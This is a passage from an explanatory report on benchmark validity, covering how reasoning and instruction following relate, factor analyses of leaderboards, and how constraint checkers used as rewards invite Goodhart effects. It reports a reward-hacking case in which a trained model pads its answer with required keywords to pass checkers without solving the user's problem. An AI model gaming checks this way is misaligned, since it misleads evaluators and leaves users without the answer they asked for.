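Larger training projects in 2026 combined the two abilities more successfully. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter base model in eight stages. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on nine million examples, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, in that order. The instruction-following stage raised the model's IFEval score from 90.5% to 94.5% and its IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%.

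Reasoning scores held up after the reasoning stage. By the end of training, GPQA had risen from 73.5% to 75.6% and AIME 2025 from 88.0% to 88.3%, while AIME 2026 had fallen from 87.4% to 86.7%. Chang and colleagues did not publish scores measured immediately after the instruction-following stage, so later training may have repaired a temporary loss. They also found that instruction training produced larger gains when it followed reasoning training than when it came straight after fine-tuning, which fits poorly with the idea that learning to reason makes a model harder to teach.

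The comparison with GLM-4.5-Air is especially useful because its developers started from the same base model as Rufus-Air's. In tests by Chang and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air scored 84.2% on AIME 2025 and 33.6% on IFBench, while Rufus-Air scored 88.3% and 76.9%. Rufus-Air was slightly better at mathematics and more than 40 points better at following unfamiliar constraints. Since the two models share a base, that gap comes from how they were trained.

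*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a reasoning model from Nvidia whose reinforcement learning began with instruction following. The model reached 83.13% on IFBench, and its thinking mode scored higher on instruction-following benchmarks than its ordinary mode. Training on constraints could, however, lower scores on benchmarks of human preference, which Nvidia corrected with later training.

There is good evidence that training that rewards only reasoning or only instruction following can damage the other ability, especially in small models and with narrow data. But these results show that better reasoning does not necessarily weaken instruction following. A model that scores well on each ability separately may still not perform well when a task requires both. When Wei and colleagues tested their models on MathIF and ReasonIF, gains in mathematics or in compliance translated only partly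 into responses that were both correct and compliant.

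## What correlations across many models show

Before-and-after comparisons show how training affected a handful of models. Leaderboards list scores for hundreds or thousands of models on the same benchmarks, so researchers can apply the ranking test to all of them.

### A small example with four tests

A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. Suppose a large group of models takes two reasoning tests and two tests of explicit constraints, with these results:

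| | Reasoning A | Reasoning B | Constraints A | Constraints B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reasoning B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Constraints A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Constraints B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Tests of the same ability correlate at 0.8 and tests of different abilities at 0.4, the pattern that convergent and discriminant validity require.

Principal component analysis finds a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. Researchers usually rescale the scores first so that each test has a variance of 1, which gives these four tests a total variance of 4. The weighted sum that varies most gives all four tests equal weight and has a variance of 2.6, or 65% of the total. The next component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, subtracts the constraint scores from the reasoning scores and has a variance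 of 1, or 25%. The last two components each measure the difference between two tests of the same ability, and each has a variance of 0.2, or 5%. These four variances are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix.

A large first component is therefore weak evidence of a single ability. The example was built with two abilities, yet the unweighted sum of the scores captures 65% of the variance because the abilities correlate.

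Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations by treating each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus an error term specific to that test. The weights are called loadings. In the example, two factors reproduce the correlations exactly. Each reasoning test has a loading of 0.89 on one factor, each constraint test has a loading of 0.89 on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.5. The square of 0.89 is about 0.8, so about 80% of the variance in each test's scores comes from its factor and 20% from its error term.

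A different set of factors fits the same table equally well. A general factor with a loading of 0.63 on all four tests adds 0.63², or about 0.4, to every correlation. A narrower factor for each pair, with the same loading, adds another 0.4 within the pair. One researcher could therefore report two correlated abilities, and another a general ability with two narrower ones, from the same data.

The choice of tests matters even more. Without the second constraint test, a single factor would explain the three remaining correlations perfectly, with loadings of 0.89 on the reasoning tests and 0.45 on the constraint test. Factor analysis would treat the other 80% of the variance in the constraint scores as error, because no other test shares it. A study therefore needs at least two tests of instruction following to find a factor for that ability.

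### Three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the team interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text) and reasoning.

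These factors do not separate knowledge from reasoning. WikiFact, a test of factual recall, had a loading of 0.82 on the comprehension factor, and MMLU had substantial loadings on both comprehension and reasoning. MATH had a loading of 0.86 on the reasoning factor, but classifying toxic comments had a similar loading of 0.83. None of the tasks tested whether models follow explicit constraints. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues expected with only 29 language models.

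Differences in training may partly explain why the factors separated. Eight of the models were instruction-tuned, and these tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). Instruction tuning moves a model away from simply continuing text, so a separate language modelling factor could appear just because only some of the models were tuned.

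Kearns describes a much larger study, in which Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They tried to group the leaderboard's tests by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but the results instead fit a general factor alongside a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Most of the tests came from MMLU, so they shared a format and a source, which makes a general factor more likely.

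The three-factor and one-factor results also differ less than they appear to. The comprehension and reasoning factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlate at 0.51, and a general factor could account for that correlation, as in the four-test example.

The research organisation Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated the rank correlation between each pair, which depends only on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (One passage of Epoch's explanation swaps the two figures.) Correlations were higher within categories than between them, as discriminant validity requires, but the difference is small, and Epoch had no category for instruction following.

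Some of these correlations are also very uncertain, because two benchmarks needed only five models in common to be compared. With five models, two unrelated tests would produce a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI adds that a wide range of release dates raises correlations. Almost any benchmark, whatever it measures, will rank GPT-2 XL (2019) below Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

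### Six benchmarks and 4,576 models

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard did test whether models follow explicit constraints, using IFEval. It scored 4,576 models on IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined how much independent information the six scores contain.

BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao checked. MATH and MuSR correlated at only about 0.5, and IFEval and MuSR at 0.32.

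These correlations don't match the usual labels well. BBH counts as a reasoning benchmark and MMLU-Pro leans towards knowledge, yet the two correlate almost perfectly (0.96), while MATH and MuSR, both reasoning benchmarks, correlate only moderately (0.5). The low correlation between IFEval and MuSR looks more like a sign of separate abilities, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5 rather than 0.96, since MuSR doesn't correlate strongly with MATH either.

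To summarise all the correlations in one number, Sha and Zhao use effective dimensionality (ED), which they calculate from the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₖ:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

ED is k when k components share the variance equally, and 1 when one component has all of it. The four-test example gives 4² / (2.6² + 1² + 0.2² + 0.2²), or 2.04, which is close to the two abilities in its design.

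For the six leaderboard scores, ED is 1.66, which could reflect either two abilities or one ability plus noise. The largest component holds 75.6% of the variance. ED would be 1.58 if a single second component held all the rest, and 1.71 if the rest were spread evenly over five components, as random noise might be. The actual value lies between these. Sha and Zhao round it to 1.7 and say that the leaderboard behaves like roughly two axes of measurement, which goes further than the number allows, though they also warn against treating ED as a count of abilities.

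Removing one benchmark at a time is more informative. Removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, more than any other benchmark. Sha and Zhao call IFEval the only irreplaceable member of the set because it correlates least with the others. However, their calculation does not scale the benchmarks to equal variance, so benchmarks with more widely spread scores have more influence. The leaderboard also has no second test of explicit constraints, so IFEval's distinctiveness could reflect instruction following in general or practice with its 25 types of constraint.

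### What averaging does to two scores

Leaderboards often combine scores into an average, which works well only if the scores agree. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are two scores, each rescaled to a variance of 1, with correlation ρ. Their sum has a variance of 2 + 2ρ and a covariance of 1 + ρ with either score. The correlation between the sum and either score is therefore

(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

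Sha and Zhao prove that no positive weighting of two scores correlates better with both than their equal-weight average does. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, the formula puts the average's correlation with each score at 0.99, so averaging loses almost no information about either. For IFEval and MuSR, the correlation is about 0.81. Doubling IFEval's weight would raise its correlation with the total to 0.93 and lower MuSR's to 0.65. These values are approximate because the formula applies to ordinary correlations and the leaderboard figures are rank correlations.

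A high correlation with an overall score, such as 0.81 with the average, is poor evidence that a benchmark measures the same thing as the rest. Even two unrelated scores would each correlate with their average at 0.71.

The loss matters to anyone choosing a model from the top of the list. The model with the best average on the six benchmarks ranked 441st on MATH. When Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six scores, another model came first in 38% of them.

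### One factor in 156 models

Scores on instruction-following benchmarks are not always statistically separate from scores on other benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A single factor explained 75% of the variance.

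| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | coding | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | scientific coding | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | unfamiliar explicit constraints | 0.861 | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench | tasks on a computer's command line | 0.834 | 70% |
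| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ-Bench | using tools in a conversation | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard academic questions | 0.768 | 59% |

IFBench ranks sixth, above MMLU-Pro. Under this model, IFBench and GPQA Diamond should correlate at about 0.81 (0.861 × 0.943), far above the 0.32 between IFEval and MuSR.

This result is weak evidence against a separate ability to follow instructions, because the set of benchmarks could not have revealed one. IFBench is the only benchmark in the set that tests explicit constraints, so any ability specific to such tests would be part of the 26% of IFBench's variance that the factor leaves unexplained. The analysis cannot separate such an ability from test error, which is also part of that 26%.

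The study's figures are nearly the same as those in *BenchScope*, although the study reports a single factor and *BenchScope* roughly two axes. A largest component with 75% of the variance on ten benchmarks would give an ED between 1.60 and 1.76, and the leaderboard's value was 1.66. The two differ in where the constraint test falls, possibly because they cover different models. The leaderboard includes thousands of open models, many of them obscure variants, while Artificial Analysis covers better-known models whose developers usually train for many skills at once. The tests differ too, since developers can train models on IFEval's well-known constraints much more easily than on IFBench's unfamiliar ones.

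A general factor found across ten popular benchmarks may not extend to other tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a small group of models an image version of Raven's matrices, in which the model must complete a visual pattern. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. However, many of the models scored close to chance, which would weaken any correlation.

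### Eight skills, one named after instruction following

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found the most factors, eight, when they tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They called one of the factors "instruction following and generation".

That name is weak evidence of a separate ability to obey constraints. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, proposed the factor names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. One task that Maimon and colleagues place under this factor is the version of TruthfulQA in which the model writes its own answers. They describe its main challenge as avoiding false statements, which a model could do perfectly while ignoring a word limit. In their table of factors, the same factor is named "Truthful Instruction Generation".

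The other factors also mix familiar categories. GPQA shares a factor with TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and MATH shares one with a test of summarising. GSM8K loads moderately on two factors, one for specialist knowledge and one for precision.

The factors are fairly stable. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared with little change. But this stability does not show how many abilities there are, because their method requires the factors to be uncorrelated. The analysis therefore has to spread a general ability across several factors, since it cannot appear as a correlation between them.

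The rule for deciding how many factors to keep also affects the count. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and checked that they covered 85% of the variance. Haznitrama and colleagues used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors with larger eigenvalues than random data of the same size would produce. Sha and Zhao applied both kinds of rule to the same data. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the eigenvalue rule gave 27 factors and parallel analysis gave four. On the coding test BigCodeBench, the counts were 43 and nine. The difference between eight factors in one study and one in another may therefore be due more to the rules than to the models.

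### How much comes from model size

Model size can make scores on unrelated tasks rise together, but it explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 of the tasks in BBH and found an average rank correlation between tasks of 0.64. This fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. Sha and Zhao found a similar drop in the correlation between MATH and MuSR, from about 0.5 to 0.32, in the 3,502 models whose size they could determine.

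Kearns then built what he calls the structured capabilities model. It adds size to factor analysis in two steps:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + the model's own deviation

score = loadings × capabilities + test error

A language model can therefore be better or worse at a skill than its size predicts, and a test can measure that skill imperfectly. The structured model also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100%. If c is the score from guessing, a score B becomes log((B − c) / (1 − B)), apart from scaling. On a test with two options, a rise from 75% to 80% adds 0.41 on this scale and a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.81, so the same gain counts for more near the top.

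In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one dominant factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor, like the general factor Ilić and Gignac reported, was an artifact of model size.

His own results do not support that conclusion. When he analyzed the transformed scores without size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size changed almost nothing, so the transformation must have split the dominant factor. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Because his method allows factors to correlate, a general ability could still appear as a correlation between the new factors.

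The structured model does have advantages. Including size improved the standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity. Kearns also tested it against principal components by predicting the best scores on a task that neither method had seen. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, though this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). These results don't bear directly on instruction following. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice, and the scorer used the probabilities of the answer letters, so no model could lose marks for writing its answer in the wrong form.

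### When a correlation changes sign

The choice of models can weaken a correlation, but it can also affect it in other ways. Sha and Zhao separately analysed the 188 leaderboard models that had detailed scores for each part of the six benchmarks.

| Pair of benchmarks | 188 models | 188 models, allowing for size |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and MuSR | −0.64 | −0.63 |
| IFEval and MuSR | −0.31 | −0.61 |
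| GPQA and IFEval | −0.27 | −0.57 |
| IFEval and MMLU-Pro | −0.15 | −0.48 |

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, so the full sample shows no sign of a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. Among only the 188 models, the correlation between IFEval and MuSR fell from 0.32 to −0.31 simply because the sample changed. The negative correlations in this smaller sample might seem to confirm that models follow instructions less well as they get better at reasoning, and Sha and Zhao link them to the trade-off that Fu and colleagues reported.

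Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to a different mix of model sizes, but their numbers do not fit that explanation. If size were the cause, controlling for it should make the correlations in the two samples similar. Yet with size controlled, the correlation between MATH and MuSR is −0.63 in the small sample and 0.32 in the large one. The correlation was also positive in each of the seven groups they took from the full leaderboard, some of which contained only models of similar size. They acknowledge that selection or training style may play a part within the small sample.

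Selection could easily have this effect. If nine models had every combination of 40, 50 and 60 on two tests, the tests would be uncorrelated. But among the models with a total of 100, which scored (40, 60), (50, 50) and (60, 40), the correlation would be −1. The sample of 188 models was not random and over-represented well-known models. If models became well known by having a good overall score, those that were weak on one benchmark must usually have been strong on another.

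### Coarse scores, fine scores and test error

The number of dimensions also depends on how finely researchers divide the scores. When Sha and Zhao used MMLU-Pro's 14 subject scores, ED was 1.1, so a model's rank in one subject nearly determined its rank in the others. When they used individual questions, ED was 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 with 118. A subject score averages over hundreds of questions, which cancels chance errors but hides real differences between questions.

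Much of the extra detail is noise. In simulations where Sha and Zhao knew the true number of abilities, ED was 1.5 to 8 times too high. BigCodeBench had an ED of 29, but only about eight of its components were larger than chance would produce. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, only the largest component appeared reliably in both, though there was weaker support for one more.

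While noise adds apparent dimensions, it also lowers the correlation between two scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from test error. MuSR has 756 questions, so a model with an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, MuSR's reliability is about 0.56. If IFEval's reliability is 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.32 between the two benchmarks would then mean a true correlation of about 0.44. Adding more models would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this downward bias.

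Scoring problems can also push a correlation up, since the same formatting mistakes can cost a model marks on both IFEval and MATH.

### Abilities or training choices

Even with perfect tests and no selection, a correlation depends on what developers chose to train. Suppose two developers each release a small and a large model. Developer A trains its models on explicit constraints from the start, and developer B adds the same training later.

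| Model | Reasoning | Compliance before B's training | Compliance after B's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| A, large | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| B, small | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| B, large | 80 | 60 | 90 |

Before developer B copies another developer's training, the correlation between reasoning and compliance is exactly 0, although the larger model from each developer is better at both. Afterwards the correlation is 0.95, even though the relation between the two abilities hasn't changed. The abilities pass the intervention test both before and after, since B raised compliance by 30 points without affecting reasoning.

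The correlation of 0.32 between IFEval and MuSR could therefore mean that only some developers of open models trained their models to follow constraints. The developers who invest most in reasoning may also invest most in instruction following, which could explain both the correlation of 0.77 between compliance and correctness on MathIF and IFBench's high loading among the 156 models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises the same problem for benchmarks in general. The essay describes a principal component analysis in which the largest component explained about half the variance and only one other was distinguishable from noise, and then only barely. It offers two explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent"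 world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

The smaller component was high for models that were good at using software to carry out tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. The evidence is slight partly because the analysis filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar data.

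A better study would follow Campbell and Fiske and measure each ability with more than one test and more than one scoring method. It would also record which models were trained on explicit constraints. If, among models with similar training, the constraint tests still correlated more strongly with each other than with the reasoning tests, neither a shared scoring method nor a difference in training would easily explain the result.

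## Using these scores as targets for capability and alignment

Training a model on explicit constraints also affects what its own score means. The program that checks whether a response meets a constraint can supply the reward during training, and the score may then rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

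### How a checker becomes a reward

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models in this way. They took an ordinary request, added one or more verifiable constraints, and had the model write 16 responses. A program rewarded each response for the constraints it met. The training method, GRPO, then compared each reward with the rest of the group:

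advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 responses meet a single constraint and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of the four has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the twelve has −0.58. Training makes responses like the four more likely and responses like the twelve less likely. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a response is true or useful, so nonsense that meets the constraint gets the same advantage as a good answer that meets it.

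### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models that do well on IFEval can follow constraints they were not trained on. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, covering counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying and some special cases. One type requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. The requests come from real chatbot conversations that the researchers had withheld from public release. People checked that each constraint made sense with its request, and programs score the responses strictly or loosely, as on IFEval.

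When Pyatkin and colleagues published IFBench in 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters could score above 80% on IFEval, but Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B scored below 50% on IFBench. They conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types, learning those types without learning to follow constraints in general. The gap alone cannot prove this, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. Keeping to a set ratio of statements to questions, for example, would be harder than avoiding commas even for a model trained on neither.

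Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the test the same and changing only the numbers used in training. For example, one model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than models trained on the tested range or a wider one. The models had therefore learned something specific to the numbers used in training, although the instruction was otherwise identical.

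Training on more varied constraints helped with unfamiliar ones. The team wrote 29 more constraint types for training, none of which appears in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's 25. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to rate answers to general requests.

| Version of the model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
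|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| With an added reward for quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported | not reported |

The constraint training raised the IFBench score by 19 points, so some of what the model learned carried over to new constraints. Scores on GSM8K (mathematics) and MMLU (knowledge) fell by only one or two points. This intervention therefore gives fairly clean evidence that instruction following is separate from the abilities those two benchmarks measure.

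How much carries over depends on the training method. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of responses in which one met every constraint and the other broke at least one. With the same prompts and starting model, GRPO beat this method by ten points on IFEval but by only 1.3 points, or about four prompts, on IFBench.

In three model families, training from an instruction-tuned model gave the higher IFEval score, while training from a base model that reasoned before answering gave the higher IFBench score. In the Llama-based pair, the model trained from the instruction-tuned version scored 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench, while the one trained from the base version scored 88.2 and 54.1. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning, although the two set-ups also differed in their earlier training.

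### When meeting the constraint spoils the answer

The trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points, and one of the paper's examples shows how much worse an answer can get. In the prompt, a flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every one-yuan price cut sells 25 more. The user asks which cut gives the highest profit, and also requires the answer to have at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder".

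The correct answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, which brings in 10,404 yuan a day. The trained model instead kept repeating the required words in bold. This response uses every keyword, highlights far more than six sections, and with enough repetition reaches the word count, so it would get full marks from the checkers without attempting the problem.

To see how common the problem was, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge how well responses answered each request with the constraint removed. The model's responses scored lower after constraint training than before it. Part of that drop may come from following the constraints users set. For example, a one-sentence summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet will be a poor summary, however skilled the writer. Comparing only responses that met the constraint, before and after training, would better show whether their quality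 had fallen.

To fix this, the team added a second reward from a model trained to predict human preferences. For a prompt with one constraint, a response that meets it gets 2 if the preference model scores it above a threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. A response that breaks the constraint gets 0, whatever its quality. A response that just repeats keywords to meet the constraint now gets much less than a good compliant answer, but still more than an excellent answer that breaks the constraint.

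This restored most of the lost quality, as the last row of the table shows, but the model kept less than a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The paper describes the model's instruction-following scores as slightly lower than with the original reward, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of almost 15 points on unfamiliar constraints. The run lasted only 1,100 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the difference.

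*VerIF* (2025) also combines programs with a model judge that checks the constraints code cannot. A model trained with both scored 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 74.7% without the judge and 76.2% without the code. Replacing the judge, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lowered the score to 76.9%. A judge can therefore improve training even for a test that programs score, but the choice of judge matters almost as much as having one.

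### Why Artificial Analysis uses IFBench

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index, and in 2025 it added IFBench, which the Allen Institute for AI built. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained the choice in a post by the institute (Ai2, 2026). He said developers cared about whether models follow instructions, and other benchmarks captured this only indirectly, through the answer formats they require. He also said IFBench was hard enough to challenge the best models.

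Jackson adds that most tests in the index saturate within about six months but that IFBench had not. In May 2026, Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. If each model answers the 300 prompts once, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about five points. The benchmark clearly separated Grok from Claude, but the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

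These scores predate the leading models of late 2026, so they do not show whether IFBench still distinguishes among the best models. It may soon stop doing so, since Nvidia's open model Nemotron-Cascade 2 already matches Grok. Jackson says that training for coding and tool use rarely improves instruction following. If so, a low score may mainly show that a developer did not train for constraints of this kind.

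### What these scores do to capability evaluation

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, sometimes to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards. Suppose a laboratory adds safeguards to any model that solves at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. A model solves 60%, but the scorer marks only 70% of its correct answers as correct. Its recorded score is 42%, so the laboratory releases it without the safeguards. In an ordinary ranking, the same error would only have moved the model down a few places.

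Refusals can have the same effect, since a model that declines a task doesn't show whether it could have done it. The evaluator should therefore count refusals, unreadable answers and wrong answers separately. It also helps to have the model attempt each task several times. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the highest scores came from responses the model rarely produced, so it could do the tasks but usually did not.

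Composite scores are also a problem because averaging can hide which ability changed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in May 2026, but their IFBench scores differed by at least 18 points. The tied scores would be of little use to a company that needs a model to follow detailed instructions.

An average score can also hide uneven changes within a single model. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measured models in six areas: coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and agent tasks. Turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20.0% to 56.7% on the AIME mathematics competition and from 55.4% to 72.1% on MMLU-Pro. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, barely changed (87.3% to 87.2%), and its score on one coding test fell from 25.0% to 16.2%. An equal-weight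 average of the six areas would still rise from 57.0 to 66.3, which looks like a broad improvement.

For this reason, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behaviour under safety tests and the developer's disclosures as separate kinds of evidence. Even with separate reporting, gains and losses within one benchmark can cancel out, as they nearly did on IFEval when Qwen3-8B was run with thinking turned on.

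### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often researchers check what their benchmarks measure. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and selected 2,189. GPT-4o mini removed clearly unsuitable papers, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. The experts recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose tasks, scored responses and justified its conclusions.

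Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 21.1% required a structured format such as JSON for at least some responses. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark was valid. The reviewers' agreement on a sample of 46 papers was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general picture. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

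Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise definition and measure any parts separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other demands, such as format, and check the answer extractor |
| Use representative tasks | Sample from the whole range of tasks and vary the prompts |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what changed and compare scores on both versions |
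| Prepare for contamination | Keep some items private and test for earlier exposure |
| Compare models statistically | Report the sample size and the uncertainty of each score |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether failures come from the ability being tested |
| Justify the validity | Connect the tasks and the scoring to the definition and to real uses |

The advice to measure only the phenomenon being tested applies most directly to reasoning scores. One suggestion is to test a required format separately and allow retries, so that an evaluator can tell a formatting failure from a failure at the task. A retry should ask the model only to restate its answer, though, because a completely new attempt also gives it another chance to solve the problem. Another suggestion, for GSM8K, is to let the model answer with a mathematical expression that the scorer evaluates, so that an arithmetic slip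 would not count as bad reasoning.

IFBench follows some of this advice by using unreleased requests and human checks, but its constraints are not a representative sample of what people ask for. Pyatkin and colleagues included only constraints that a short program could check, and acknowledge that some seem contrived as a result. A developer who trains towards the score will therefore improve the model most on the instructions that are easiest to check.

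### From obeying a word limit to serving someone's intent

A model is aligned, roughly speaking, if it does what its users and developers intend without causing serious harm to others. Treating a high score on IFEval or IFBench as evidence of alignment means assuming that a model which obeys word limits also follows instructions in general, that a model which follows instructions serves its users' purposes, and that a model which serves its users behaves well.

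It is uncertain whether success with word limits carries over to instructions in general. Success does not reliably carry over even between format tests, since models that mastered IFEval's 25 constraint types did much worse on IFBench. Format tests also rarely include the hardest case, in which two people with different authority give conflicting instructions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of a poetry bot that a developer has told to always reply with a single haiku. A user asks it for three to choose from. OpenAI's rules give the developer's instruction priority here, so the right response is one haiku. A program could count the poems, but someone would first have to decide whether it should check for the developer's number or the user's.

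A response may also follow the wording of an instruction without serving its purpose. The flower-shop response met its constraints but didn't give the user a price. In other cases, a model can serve the purpose by breaking the wording. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice. A cook might prefer a clear recipe that repeats "the", but the checker would fail it. Since the user asked for unique words, the most helpful response might be to follow the rule as far as possible and explain the problem.

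A model that understands its user perfectly may still behave badly, because the user may want something harmful. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions in exactly three bullet points, a model that supplies them passes the format check, and one that refuses in a single sentence fails it. IFEval's score does not show which of these a model would do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that users can freely change the format of a response, but that no instruction from a user or developer can override the company's firm safety limits.

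### The place of instructions in OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they must go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped most of the detailed style rules and now expects models to adapt to people's preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

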